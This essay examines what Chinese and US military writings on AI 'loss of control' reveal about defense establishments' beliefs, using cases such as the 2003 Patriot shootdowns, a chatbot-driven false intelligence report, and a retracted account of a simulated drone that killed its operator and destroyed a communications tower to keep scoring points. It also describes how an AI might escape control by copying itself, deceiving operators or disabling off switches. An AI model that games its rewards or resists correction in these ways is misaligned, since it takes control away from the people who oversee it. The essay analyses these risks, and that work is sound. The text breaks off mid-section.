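# What military writings on the controllability of AI show about the beliefs of defense establishments

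## Intelligentized warfare, autonomous weapons and the texts that discuss them

China and the United States are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and into software that helps commanders choose targets and plan operations. Military writers in both countries have warned that people may lose control of these systems, but it is often hard to tell what they mean by this.

An officer who writes that unmanned weapons may go "out of control" in battle could mean either of two things. The officer may be thinking of a drone that loses its radio link, mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one and attacks it. That is a serious but ordinary fault, and engineers can hope to fix it with better sensors, more testing or an off switch. Or the officer may believe that a capable enough AI could act against its commanders' intentions and keep them from stopping it. Chinese writers use the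 same word, *shikong* (失控), for a malfunctioning weapon, an escalating crisis and an AI that has escaped its controllers.

Commanders who hold only the first belief have reason to test their weapons harder and then field more of them, while those who hold the second have reason to avoid building some systems and to want their rivals to do the same.

### The People's Liberation Army and its three phases

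The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises China's main armed services, including the navy and air force. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, a small committee of mostly senior officers chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. China formally has two such commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, but in practice they have the same members. The Ministry of National Defense deals with foreign militaries and the press, and commands no troops.

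Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three phases, listed in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for a research center at Georgetown University. Mechanization (机械化) is the phase of engines and armor. Informatization (信息化) adds information technology, which improves command, guides precision strikes and makes it possible to fight in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization (智能化) is, broadly, the military use of AI and other advanced technologies, and "intelligentized warfare" is the kind of war Chinese planners expect it to produce.

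Xi adopted the term "intelligentization" in 2017, in a speech to the Party's 19th Congress. The phases overlap. In that speech, Xi told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, while also speeding up intelligentization. The government's 2019 defense white paper also addressed intelligentization. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, then directed the military to develop all three together.

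Part of the attraction is the chance to catch up with the United States. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who once served on the staff of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The Chinese specialists Bresnick read expect AI to find targets sooner, shorten the time between seeing and deciding, and gradually take people off the battlefield. But the PLA has published no guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and Bresnick thinks the term is deliberately vague. A Chinese author who uses it may therefore mean anything from better image recognition to armies of machines.

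### The Department of Defense and its directives

The US Department of Defense runs the American armed forces under a civilian secretary, who answers to the president. Since September 2025, it has also used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Directive 3000.09, an order from the leadership of the Department of Defense to the department, governs autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January of that year. It applies to every part of the department, including the secretary's own office, the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. Officials who develop or field weapons must follow it while it is in force.

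Nothing else in American military writing on AI has quite the same status. A general giving a speech may be announcing policy or thinking aloud. Research institutes that write studies for the department offer advice it can ignore. Officers who publish journal articles usually note that the views are their own.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ran out in early September 2026, so a quotation from the directive now needs a date. The definitions in common use come from the January 2023 text.

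The memorandum also defines two terms that help interpret the officer's ambiguous sentence. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". A drone that misidentifies half its targets is unreliable, but it is still controllable if its crew can always recall it.

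### Autonomous weapons and the human's place in the loop

Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. CSIS describes this as a functional definition because it depends on what the human does in targeting, regardless of the hardware.

A weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent, so a warning about autonomous weapons is not necessarily a warning about intelligent ones. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, long before the current generation of AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, treats the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

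Scholars more often describe the same distinctions by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, no person is involved after activation.

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, illustrates the first two. Anduril has marketed it as able to carry out the whole mission while an operator supervises, which puts the human on the loop. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop, even though the drone is the same. Just Security reasonably concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on what its owners let it do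 as well as on what it can do.

The usual recent example of a weapon with the human out of the loop is the V2U, a Russian drone that carries its own warhead and that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025. It can reportedly pick out and attack targets where jamming has cut every radio link. Specialists are inconsistent even about this case. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it counts Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

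The Pentagon's "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons correspond roughly to a human on the loop. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, correspond roughly to a human in the loop. The match is inexact because an operator may be able to select a target but not call off the attack. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones, in what it called Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path, rank the targets it saw and detonate even after it lost the pilot's signal. Once the signal was lost, the operator could no longer call off the attack.

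None of this vocabulary is universal. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks, so a Chinese author writing about such weapons may not have the Pentagon's category in mind.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. A program that spots tanks in drone footage is narrow AI, however accurate it is. An AGI could study the footage, draft the orders, write the software that coordinates the drones, and then learn an unfamiliar staff job about as well as a capable officer.

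Generality and autonomy vary independently. The Harpy was autonomous in the Pentagon's sense but could do almost nothing except home in on radars. A general-purpose AI that drafts plans at headquarters might have no weapon attached, and would then fall outside the usual reading of Directive 3000.09. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close part of that gap by counting the software that selects targets and commands munitions as a weapon system in its own right.

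AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the change extends to the military. A Pentagon document from late 2026 that discusses the risks of superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a program that schedules truck repairs.

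### The kinds of text

The evidence about what the two establishments believe comes from five main kinds of writing, and each side publishes more of some kinds than others.

| Kind of text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding policy | Orders and regulations of the Central Military Commission, many of them secret | Presidential memoranda; department directives such as 3000.09 |
| Official textbooks and doctrine | Books from the PLA's academies, such as *Science of Military Strategy* | Doctrine publications of the Joint Staff and the services |
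| Military newspaper | *PLA Daily*, the official paper of the Central Military Commission, which also prints articles on military theory | No close counterpart; papers such as *Army Times* are commercial |
| Journal articles by officers | Journals of the PLA's academies and of the defense industry | Journals such as *Military Review* and *Joint Force Quarterly* |
| Spokesmen's statements | Press conferences of the Ministry of National Defense | Pentagon briefings and press releases |

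Some texts don't fit neatly into one row. Xi's 2017 speech and the 2019 white paper set a direction for the whole PLA but don't give individual officers specific instructions. Others come in pairs, such as the directive the Pentagon reissued in 2023 and the accompanying press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The release introduced the policy to the public, but a program manager who wants to know what the rules allow still has to read the directive.

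The Pentagon cleared Directive 3000.09 for public release and posted it online, so anyone can read the binding American text. China's binding texts are mostly inaccessible, while Chinese commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles on AI in war number in the thousands, by Bresnick's estimate. Anyone who compares the two countries is therefore likely to be comparing an American order with a Chinese essay, and the two are not equally strong evidence.

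The essays are not all by soldiers, either. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding it. People at the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of those, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from a ministry, from companies without clear military ties or from writers with no stated affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals managed by the PLA, the defense industry or another arm of the state, so "Chinese military writing" is a fair description of where they were published but not of who wrote them.

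These authors wrote in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, so they were less likely to be performing for a foreign audience, though they still had to consider censors and their own careers. Most are enthusiastic about AI, but many doubt that current systems are trustworthy enough for war. They warn that these systems could attack friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war through an error.

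## Different meanings of losing control of a military AI system

Military authors use "loss of control" for at least six things: malfunction, behavior nobody foresaw, seizure by an enemy or hacker, a crisis that moves faster than political leaders can decide, people deferring to a machine, and a system escaping human control. A single accident can involve several of these, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

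### The six meanings

In a malfunction, a part or program fails to work as designed. For example, a camera ices over or a radio loses power. The crew may lose control of the machine for a few minutes or permanently, and engineers respond with repairs, sturdier parts and backups.

A military AI system can behave in ways nobody foresaw even when every component works as designed. Its designers may never have imagined the circumstances, or a program that learns from experience may have found a solution its trainers hadn't thought of. The unexpected behavior may even be welcome. In these cases people have lost the ability to predict the system, though they may still be able to stop it.

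An enemy or hacker who breaks into a drone's command link can turn the drone against its owners. The drone is still under human control, but the wrong people control it. Encryption and secure software help defend against this. Just Security lists hacking, unanticipated interactions with the environment and "unintended engagement" together as weaknesses of autonomous weapons. But an unintended engagement is an outcome, which a hacker or a malfunction could produce.

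A crisis can escalate faster than governments can make decisions, even when every weapon works and every operator follows orders. Suppose two navies program their ships to return fire within seconds. One stray shot could start a battle before either government had discussed whether it wanted one. More accurate weapons would do little to prevent this, but requiring ships to wait longer before returning fire might.

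In cases of deference, people could overrule the machine but don't. An officer may have the authority and time to reject a recommendation, but approve it anyway because the machine is usually right. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) connects this to "automation bias", the tendency to trust what an automated system reports and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that users of language models rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, a behavior the researchers call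 "cognitive surrender".

Escape from human control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and its own abilities prevent people from correcting or stopping it. The last condition excludes many weapons that nobody can recall. Operators can't recall a drone like Russia's V2U once jamming cuts its radio link, but the cause is the jamming, and the drone will come down when its power runs out. An escaped AI might prevent people from stopping it by copying itself to other computers, deceiving its operators or disabling its off switch.

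### What *shikong* covers

The Chinese word *shikong* combines 失 (lose) and 控 (control). It needs no object, so an author can write that a thing has "lost control" without stating who lost control of it, or how. In everyday Chinese, the word can describe a skidding car or a bad temper.

The Chinese word 失控 (*shikong*), "out of control", can cover most of the six meanings. In 无人机失控, "the drone goes out of control", the cause could be a broken part, an unforeseen reaction or enemy interference. In 局势失控, "the situation gets out of control", the word describes a crisis that the people managing it can no longer control. 人工智能失控, "AI goes out of control", may refer to escape, but it could just as well refer to a faulty program. The word fits deference least well, since a commander who approves everything a machine proposes hasn't obviously lost control of it. The natural word for that is 依赖 (*yilai*),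 "dependence".

"Loss of control" is a correct translation of *shikong*, but it doesn't settle what the author meant. The surrounding words are more useful for that. The author may give a cause, such as 故障 (*guzhang*, malfunction) or 劫持 (*jiechi*, hijacking), while 摆脱人类控制 (*baituo renlei kongzhi*, "break free of human control") suggests escape. American texts need the same care, because English is no more exact and people describe both a runaway truck and a rogue AI as "out of control".

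### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that uses computers to classify the objects its radar detects and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado, descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight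 path changed.

The Patriot misidentified the Tornado partly because the aircraft's identification equipment had malfunctioned, most likely after a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. But the Patriot's computer worked as programmed. Its programmers had written very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado happened to meet them.

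The Patriot crew also deferred to the system, because the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust it. US Central Command's investigation, summarized in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this precaution contributed to the next shooting. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless someone halts it, so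 the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward the false track, searched with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't done so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, two of them against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate, 18%, unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, blamed the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With 60 batteries on watch, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

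The crews did not foresee any of this, but Hawley had foreseen most of it. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automating air defense, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened". When military authors call a machine's behavior unforeseeable, they may mean only that its operators did not foresee it.

The Patriot batteries did not escape human control. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense, and they launched nothing more in that campaign. To fix the system itself, the Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", which assumes that operators can control a Patriot once they have suitable software, displays and training.

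### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

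According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice. First the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. Then the analyst had AI write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the error look like conventional analysis.

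The evidence is weaker than for the Patriot shootings, which official investigators examined. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. Keating adds that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst's use of AI led to the mistake.

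If CNN's account is right, the chatbot was unreliable, and its error spread because people deferred to it. The analyst could have checked the answer, but officers who received the finished report may not have known that it included a chatbot's judgment for them to question. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

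One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". A fight during the boarding could have become a crisis that escalated too fast for either government to manage. But no autonomous weapon was involved, and people made every decision to act on the report and were able to call the operation off.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. In his account, the drone lost points when the operator refused permission, so it killed the operator. After the trainers penalized it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

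The simulation never took place. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had not run any such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

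The story is some evidence of what Hamilton thought could happen, but not of how real drones behave. Even in his correction, he called the result "a plausible outcome" and said the Air Force would not need an experiment to recognize it.

Unlike the Patriot, the imagined drone works against correction. It doesn't need malice to do this, because its trainers rewarded it for destroying missile sites when they wanted it to destroy only the sites its operator approved. AI researchers call the resulting behavior "specification gaming". But the drone would need considerable ability to connect the lost points to the operator's refusals, and the refusals to a particular tower.

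Even so, the story is not a clear case of escape, because it doesn't explain how the drone would have got around human controls. The War Zone pointed out that a separate kill switch might have stopped the drone, and asked why the trainers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible. It's also unclear how the drone could attack the operator at all if it needed human approval for every strike, unless, as The War Zone suggested, it could rewrite its own rules.

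### When a surprising weapon is still under control

A drone can be unpredictable but still controllable in the White House memorandum's sense if its crew can monitor and correct it. It might take a route the crew never expected, yet turn around as soon as they recalled it. Similarly, most people who play against a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but they can close the program whenever they like.

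Unpredictable behavior becomes a problem for control when people can't respond to it. They may not have time. Those who fired on the Tornado had a minute, and Hawley thinks intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for people to take a direct part. People may also fail to recognize the error. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they saw no reason to on their screen. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, whatever its official operating mode. Finally, people may have no way to reach the machine, as when Ukrainian operators' drones lost their signal over Russian airfields.

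In each of these situations, other people could in principle give the operators what they need, such as more time, better information or a stronger radio link. Hamilton's imagined drone is a harder problem because its trainers failed to predict how it would respond to correction. If people can't tell how a system will respond when they try to switch it off, they can't rely on the switch to protect them from its other unexpected behavior, and an unpredictable system begins to become one that escapes control. An officer who writes only that AI is a "black box", meaning that people can't follow how it reaches its results, is making a weaker claim than that people can't predict how it will respond to correction.

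### Five questions for reading a warning

A reader can narrow down what an author means by "loss of control" by asking five questions, applied below to the three cases.

| Question | Patriot shootings | Chinese ship | Hamilton's imagined drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the failure? | Broad criteria, faulty identification equipment, a false radar track and misplaced trust | A chatbot's error that people passed on | Points for the wrong result |
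| Does the system work against correction? | No | No | Yes |
| How far does the harm spread? | Two aircraft and their crews | Possibly to a war between nuclear powers | An operator and a communications tower |
| Is it a present weapon or a future, more capable AI? | A present weapon | A present chatbot | A hypothetical drone |
| What remedy is proposed? | More operator control and better identification | Human checks on AI-generated intelligence | The War Zone suggested a separate kill switch |

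The question about correction matters most, because only one of the six meanings requires a system that resists being stopped. Readers can infer much less from the scale of the harm alone. A chatbot came closest to causing a war, while Hamilton's imaginary drone resisted control but killed only one person. An author who predicts catastrophe may therefore be thinking of a false alarm between nuclear powers rather than an AI that escapes control.

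Authors often don't specify what would cause a loss of control, but the remedy they propose can indicate what they have in mind. Someone who asks for more testing probably expects faults that testing can find, and someone who wants encrypted links expects an enemy to attack them. A call not to build a system is harder to interpret, because it may come from fear that the system will escape, fear of a runaway crisis, or a legal objection to machines that kill.

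A Chinese military journal might print a sentence like this invented one: "Once an intelligent unmanned weapon goes out of control (*shikong*) on a complex battlefield, it may attack its own side, so people must keep the means to shut it down."

The author doesn't say what would cause the loss of control. "Complex battlefield" suggests confusing conditions or enemy jamming, but the phrase is too vague to show which. The sentence doesn't describe the weapon resisting correction, and the author seems to expect a shutdown to succeed. The harm is limited to nearby friendly forces. "Intelligent unmanned weapon" could describe a drone already in service, and the author doesn't mention AGI or any future leap in ability. The proposed remedy is an off switch. People who fear an AI escaping human control want off switches too, but they would normally also discuss how to keep the switch working against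 a system able to disable it.

The sentence is most reasonably read as a worry about unreliable weapons, whether the cause is malfunction, unforeseen behavior or enemy interference. The author may also privately fear that an AI system could escape, but this sentence is not evidence of that.

If the sentence instead ended with "it may learn to prevent people from shutting it down, so no country should develop one," *shikong* would mean escape, even though the word and everything before it stayed the same. The cause would be what the weapon can learn, the weapon would resist correction, and the remedy would be not to build it.

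## What a published military text can show about belief

If a PLA journal described *shikong* ("loss of control") as a weapon learning to prevent people from shutting it down, readers would know what the author meant by the term. They still wouldn't know whether the officers who buy and command China's weapons expect this to happen. The author might be expressing a belief that senior officers share, or might just be filling out a list of risks because the journal wanted one.

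### Known, printable, committed, believed

A military text can be evidence that someone in the institution knows of an idea, that the idea is allowed in print, that the institution is committed to it, or that the people who make decisions believe it.

One article is enough to show that someone knows of an idea. In 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science published a list of problems with military AI. One was "the emergence of a super intelligence that can evolve itself" and might come to enslave humanity, as translated in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf 2022), a short survey of Chinese writing on the subject. So at least a few people at a PLA research institute had come across the idea of escape by 2019.

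The same article shows that the idea could be published in that journal at that time. The editor of a newspaper sent to every unit might have cut the paragraph, and the journal's own editors might cut it today.

Institutional commitment means that an institution has repeatedly authorized a position in print, whatever its members privately believe. A single article can't establish that, even one in *PLA Daily*. In 2021, the paper ran a column in which two writers disagreed about whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. One expected machines to do nearly all the fighting. The other argued that people must always control the "right to fire". The PLA can't have been committed to both views, and Metcalf takes the column as a sign that the PLA hadn't yet settled on a position.

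Belief is harder to establish from published texts, because leaders may believe something they have never allowed anyone to publish, and an institution may hold to a position for decades after its leaders have stopped believing it.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that *PLA Daily* has insisted for years, and more and more often, that human commanders keep the final authority over AI. Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, so its articles can't show what individual officers privately think. Lim calls the insistence on human command "evidence not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment".

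In March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues used thousands of Chinese military procurement requests to argue that China's leaders don't fully trust their own chain of command, and may want AI decision aids to make up for a weak officer corps. If they are right, the PLA is seeking machines to do part of what its newspaper reserves for commanders. The published commitment to human command would still be real, since an officer who contradicted it in print would be departing from the approved position, but it would be a poor guide to what Xi Jinping wants.

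### Two readings of silence

A reader who finds little in Chinese military writing about AI that resists its operators has to decide how to interpret that scarcity. Lim faced the same problem with a different subject.

Xi has been purging the high command, and five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report that their units are readier than they are. If the PLA feeds those reports to its decision aids, the software will learn from false data. Lim searched roughly 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles on AI, command or Party control for this argument. The newspaper often discusses bad training data and increasingly discusses fabricated data, but no article connects the pressure purges put on officers to the quality of the data military AI depends on.

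Nobody writes in the commission's own newspaper that its chairman's campaign teaches officers to lie. Officers may have noticed this but be unable to publish it, or they may have failed to recognize the problem. Lim concludes that open sources can't settle which explanation is true, but points out that even the first has consequences, because an army can't use its press to debate a problem or train against it if nobody may name it there.

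I would not carry this over to escape without a change.

A third possible explanation for the silence about an AI that resists shutdown is that PLA authors know the idea but think it too remote to be worth an article. The 2019 list makes it hard to argue that the PLA as a whole has not seen the idea. It also shows that at least one specialist journal would print it, but not whether *PLA Daily* would.

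### Borrowed worries

PLA authors often raise a concern by describing someone else's. Metcalf gives the example of a researcher who thinks the PLA should worry about who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The researcher makes the point by summarizing Western scholars who worry about it. Recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, and the PLA treats its specific plans for new technology as state secrets. A summary of foreign research brings the concern to Chinese readers without recommending a policy or revealing those plans.

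But an author with no such concern could write the same summary. PLA analysts follow Western research closely, and some of them simply report on it. Others may want to show that American weapons are dangerous. A scholar may also cite foreign researchers because they have done most of the published work on a question. In 2021, two researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a PLA-funded article on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons that cited only publications from outside China. The reference list alone doesn't show which of these motives they had.

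A text gives better evidence of its author's beliefs where it goes beyond its sources. The two researchers went beyond theirs when they concluded, as their own judgment, that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines. An author who summarized a Western experiment on AI that evades shutdown and then proposed a test for Chinese systems would give similar evidence, whereas a summary alone would mainly show that the PLA knows about the experiment.

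Metcalf advises readers to "read between the lines" and to compare several sources. This is probably unavoidable, but it makes it easy for readers to find what they expected. A reader who treats every concern repeated from Western scholarship as an indirect admission of the PLA's own fears will conclude that the PLA fears whatever Western scholars are writing about.

### Ranking the sources

Analysts give more weight to a Chinese text when a more senior body approved it and when more people have to obey it. Orders and regulations of the Central Military Commission get the most weight. They can also reveal belief better than essays do, because leaders rarely forbid something unless they think someone is doing it. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim reasonably infers that the leadership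 knows some units fake their readiness.

Analysts cannot obtain most such documents, and Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI, so they rely on less authoritative sources. Textbooks from the PLA's academies show what the institution wants its officers to learn. *PLA Daily* has an implicit authority because the Party vets it and the whole army receives it, though a position the paper repeats for years is stronger evidence than a single column. Journal articles have less authority still. They can be more specific, but they represent only their writers' views.

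Even a text from a high authority may reveal little about a military's beliefs. In December 2021, the Chinese government submitted an official position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference, asking countries to follow "the principle of AI for good" and obey international law. Metcalf thinks documents like this offer little insight into the PLA's own views, because they state aspirations more than they propose actions.

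American texts have to be assessed differently. Directive 3000.09 is public and binding, so it establishes the Pentagon's commitment without a count of newspaper articles. But it commits the department only to conduct, and a department can order precautions against a danger its leaders think unlikely, just as airlines carry life jackets on flights that barely cross water.

An American officer's article does not commit the Defense Department to any position, but it is usually better evidence of what its author thinks than a Chinese officer's article is. Although American officers still have careers and security rules to consider, they can disagree with one another in print at less risk, and they don't need to attribute their own views to foreign scholars. So many of them publish that a determined reader can find one who holds almost any view.

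### How far a warning should move a reader

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A reader multiplies the starting odds by the ratio to get the new odds. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the PLA or the Pentagon.

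Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the leaders of a defense establishment believe AI could escape human control. The reader then finds an article in the military press warning that intelligent weapons may go out of control. Suppose the chance of finding such an article is 90% if the leaders hold this belief and 80% if they don't, because unreliable weapons are reason enough to write one. The article should then raise the reader's probability only to about 22%.

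In a hypothetical set of 1,000 defense establishments, 200 have leaders who believe AI could escape human control and 800 do not. An article warning of escape would appear in 180 of the first group and 640 of the second. Of the 820 establishments where it appears, 180 have leaders who believe the warning, or about 22%. The article therefore raises the probability that leaders hold this belief only slightly, from 20% to 22%.

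Now suppose the article warns that a system may resist being shut down. If an establishment's leaders believe AI could escape control, the chance that the warning appears is only 0.3, because secrecy and caution may keep it out of print. If they don't believe this, the chance is 0.03, because few authors have another reason to write it. Then 60 of the 200 establishments whose leaders believe AI could escape control would publish the warning, as would 24 of the 800 whose leaders don't. So 60 of the 84 establishments that publish it, or 71%, have leaders who believe this.

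| What the reader finds | Chance if leaders believe in escape | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning that weapons may go out of control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| A warning that a system may resist being shut down | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| The same warning, as a summary of foreign research | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 33% |
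| No warning about resisting shutdown | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 15% |

The rarer warning changes the reader's estimate more because it better distinguishes between the two hypotheses, not because it sounds more alarming. An article predicting that runaway weapons will destroy whole cities would leave the estimate near 22% if writers who fear only malfunctions would publish it about as often as writers who fear runaway weapons.

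In the third row, the author has borrowed the warning from Western scholars. Authors have more reasons to summarize foreign research than to raise the danger themselves, so a borrowed warning is more likely to appear even without belief, which makes it weaker evidence. In the last row, no warning appears. This lowers the probability from 20% to 15%, but only if a warning could have been published. If censors would have removed any warning, its absence is equally likely under both hypotheses and the probability stays at 20%.

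The answer also depends heavily on the reader's initial estimate. Someone who first put the chance that the leaders believe in escape at 5% would raise it to about 34% after the warning about shutdown, and could still reasonably think that they don't.

### Why ten articles are not ten observations

A reader who finds ten general warnings can multiply by the ratio ten times only if each article gives independent evidence. Doing so would raise the probability from 20% to about 45%.

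In a controlled press, the articles are usually not independent. Once the institution has approved a line, officers who agree with it repeat it, and so do officers who have never thought about it, because repeating it is safe. After the first article, the other nine were likely to appear whether or not the leaders believed that AI could escape control, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and they add little evidence of that belief.

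The repetition does show that the institution has kept authorizing the line, so Lim can use large counts as evidence of commitment without making any claim about sincerity. Lim's searches matched keywords, so the counts measure how often the paper frames an issue in certain ways and don't replace a close reading of the articles.

A second article is stronger evidence of belief if its author had an independent reason to write it. An officer might raise the danger of losing control of an AI system before there was an official position to follow, or an engineer might report a test in which this happened. The evidence would be stronger still if the institution gave up something because of the danger, for example by cancelling a useful weapon because its designers could not guarantee that it would accept a shutdown order.

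### The dispute over Soviet military writings

American analysts faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union believed it could win a nuclear war. Much of the evidence came from the writings of Soviet officers. The analysts later had a rare chance to check their answers.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought the writings were clear. In July 1977 he published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. Gadecki (1977) reported in *U.S. Defense*, an article for the Harvard Crimson, that Pipes told a dinner audience that October that most of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the "theory of mutual destruction". This theory, usually known as mutual assured destruction, held that neither side could gain from a nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.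 Pipes thought the Soviets rejected it. He had been a prominent member of Team B, a group of outsiders whom the director of central intelligence invited in 1976 to write a rival assessment from classified material. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed "nuclear war could be fought and won".

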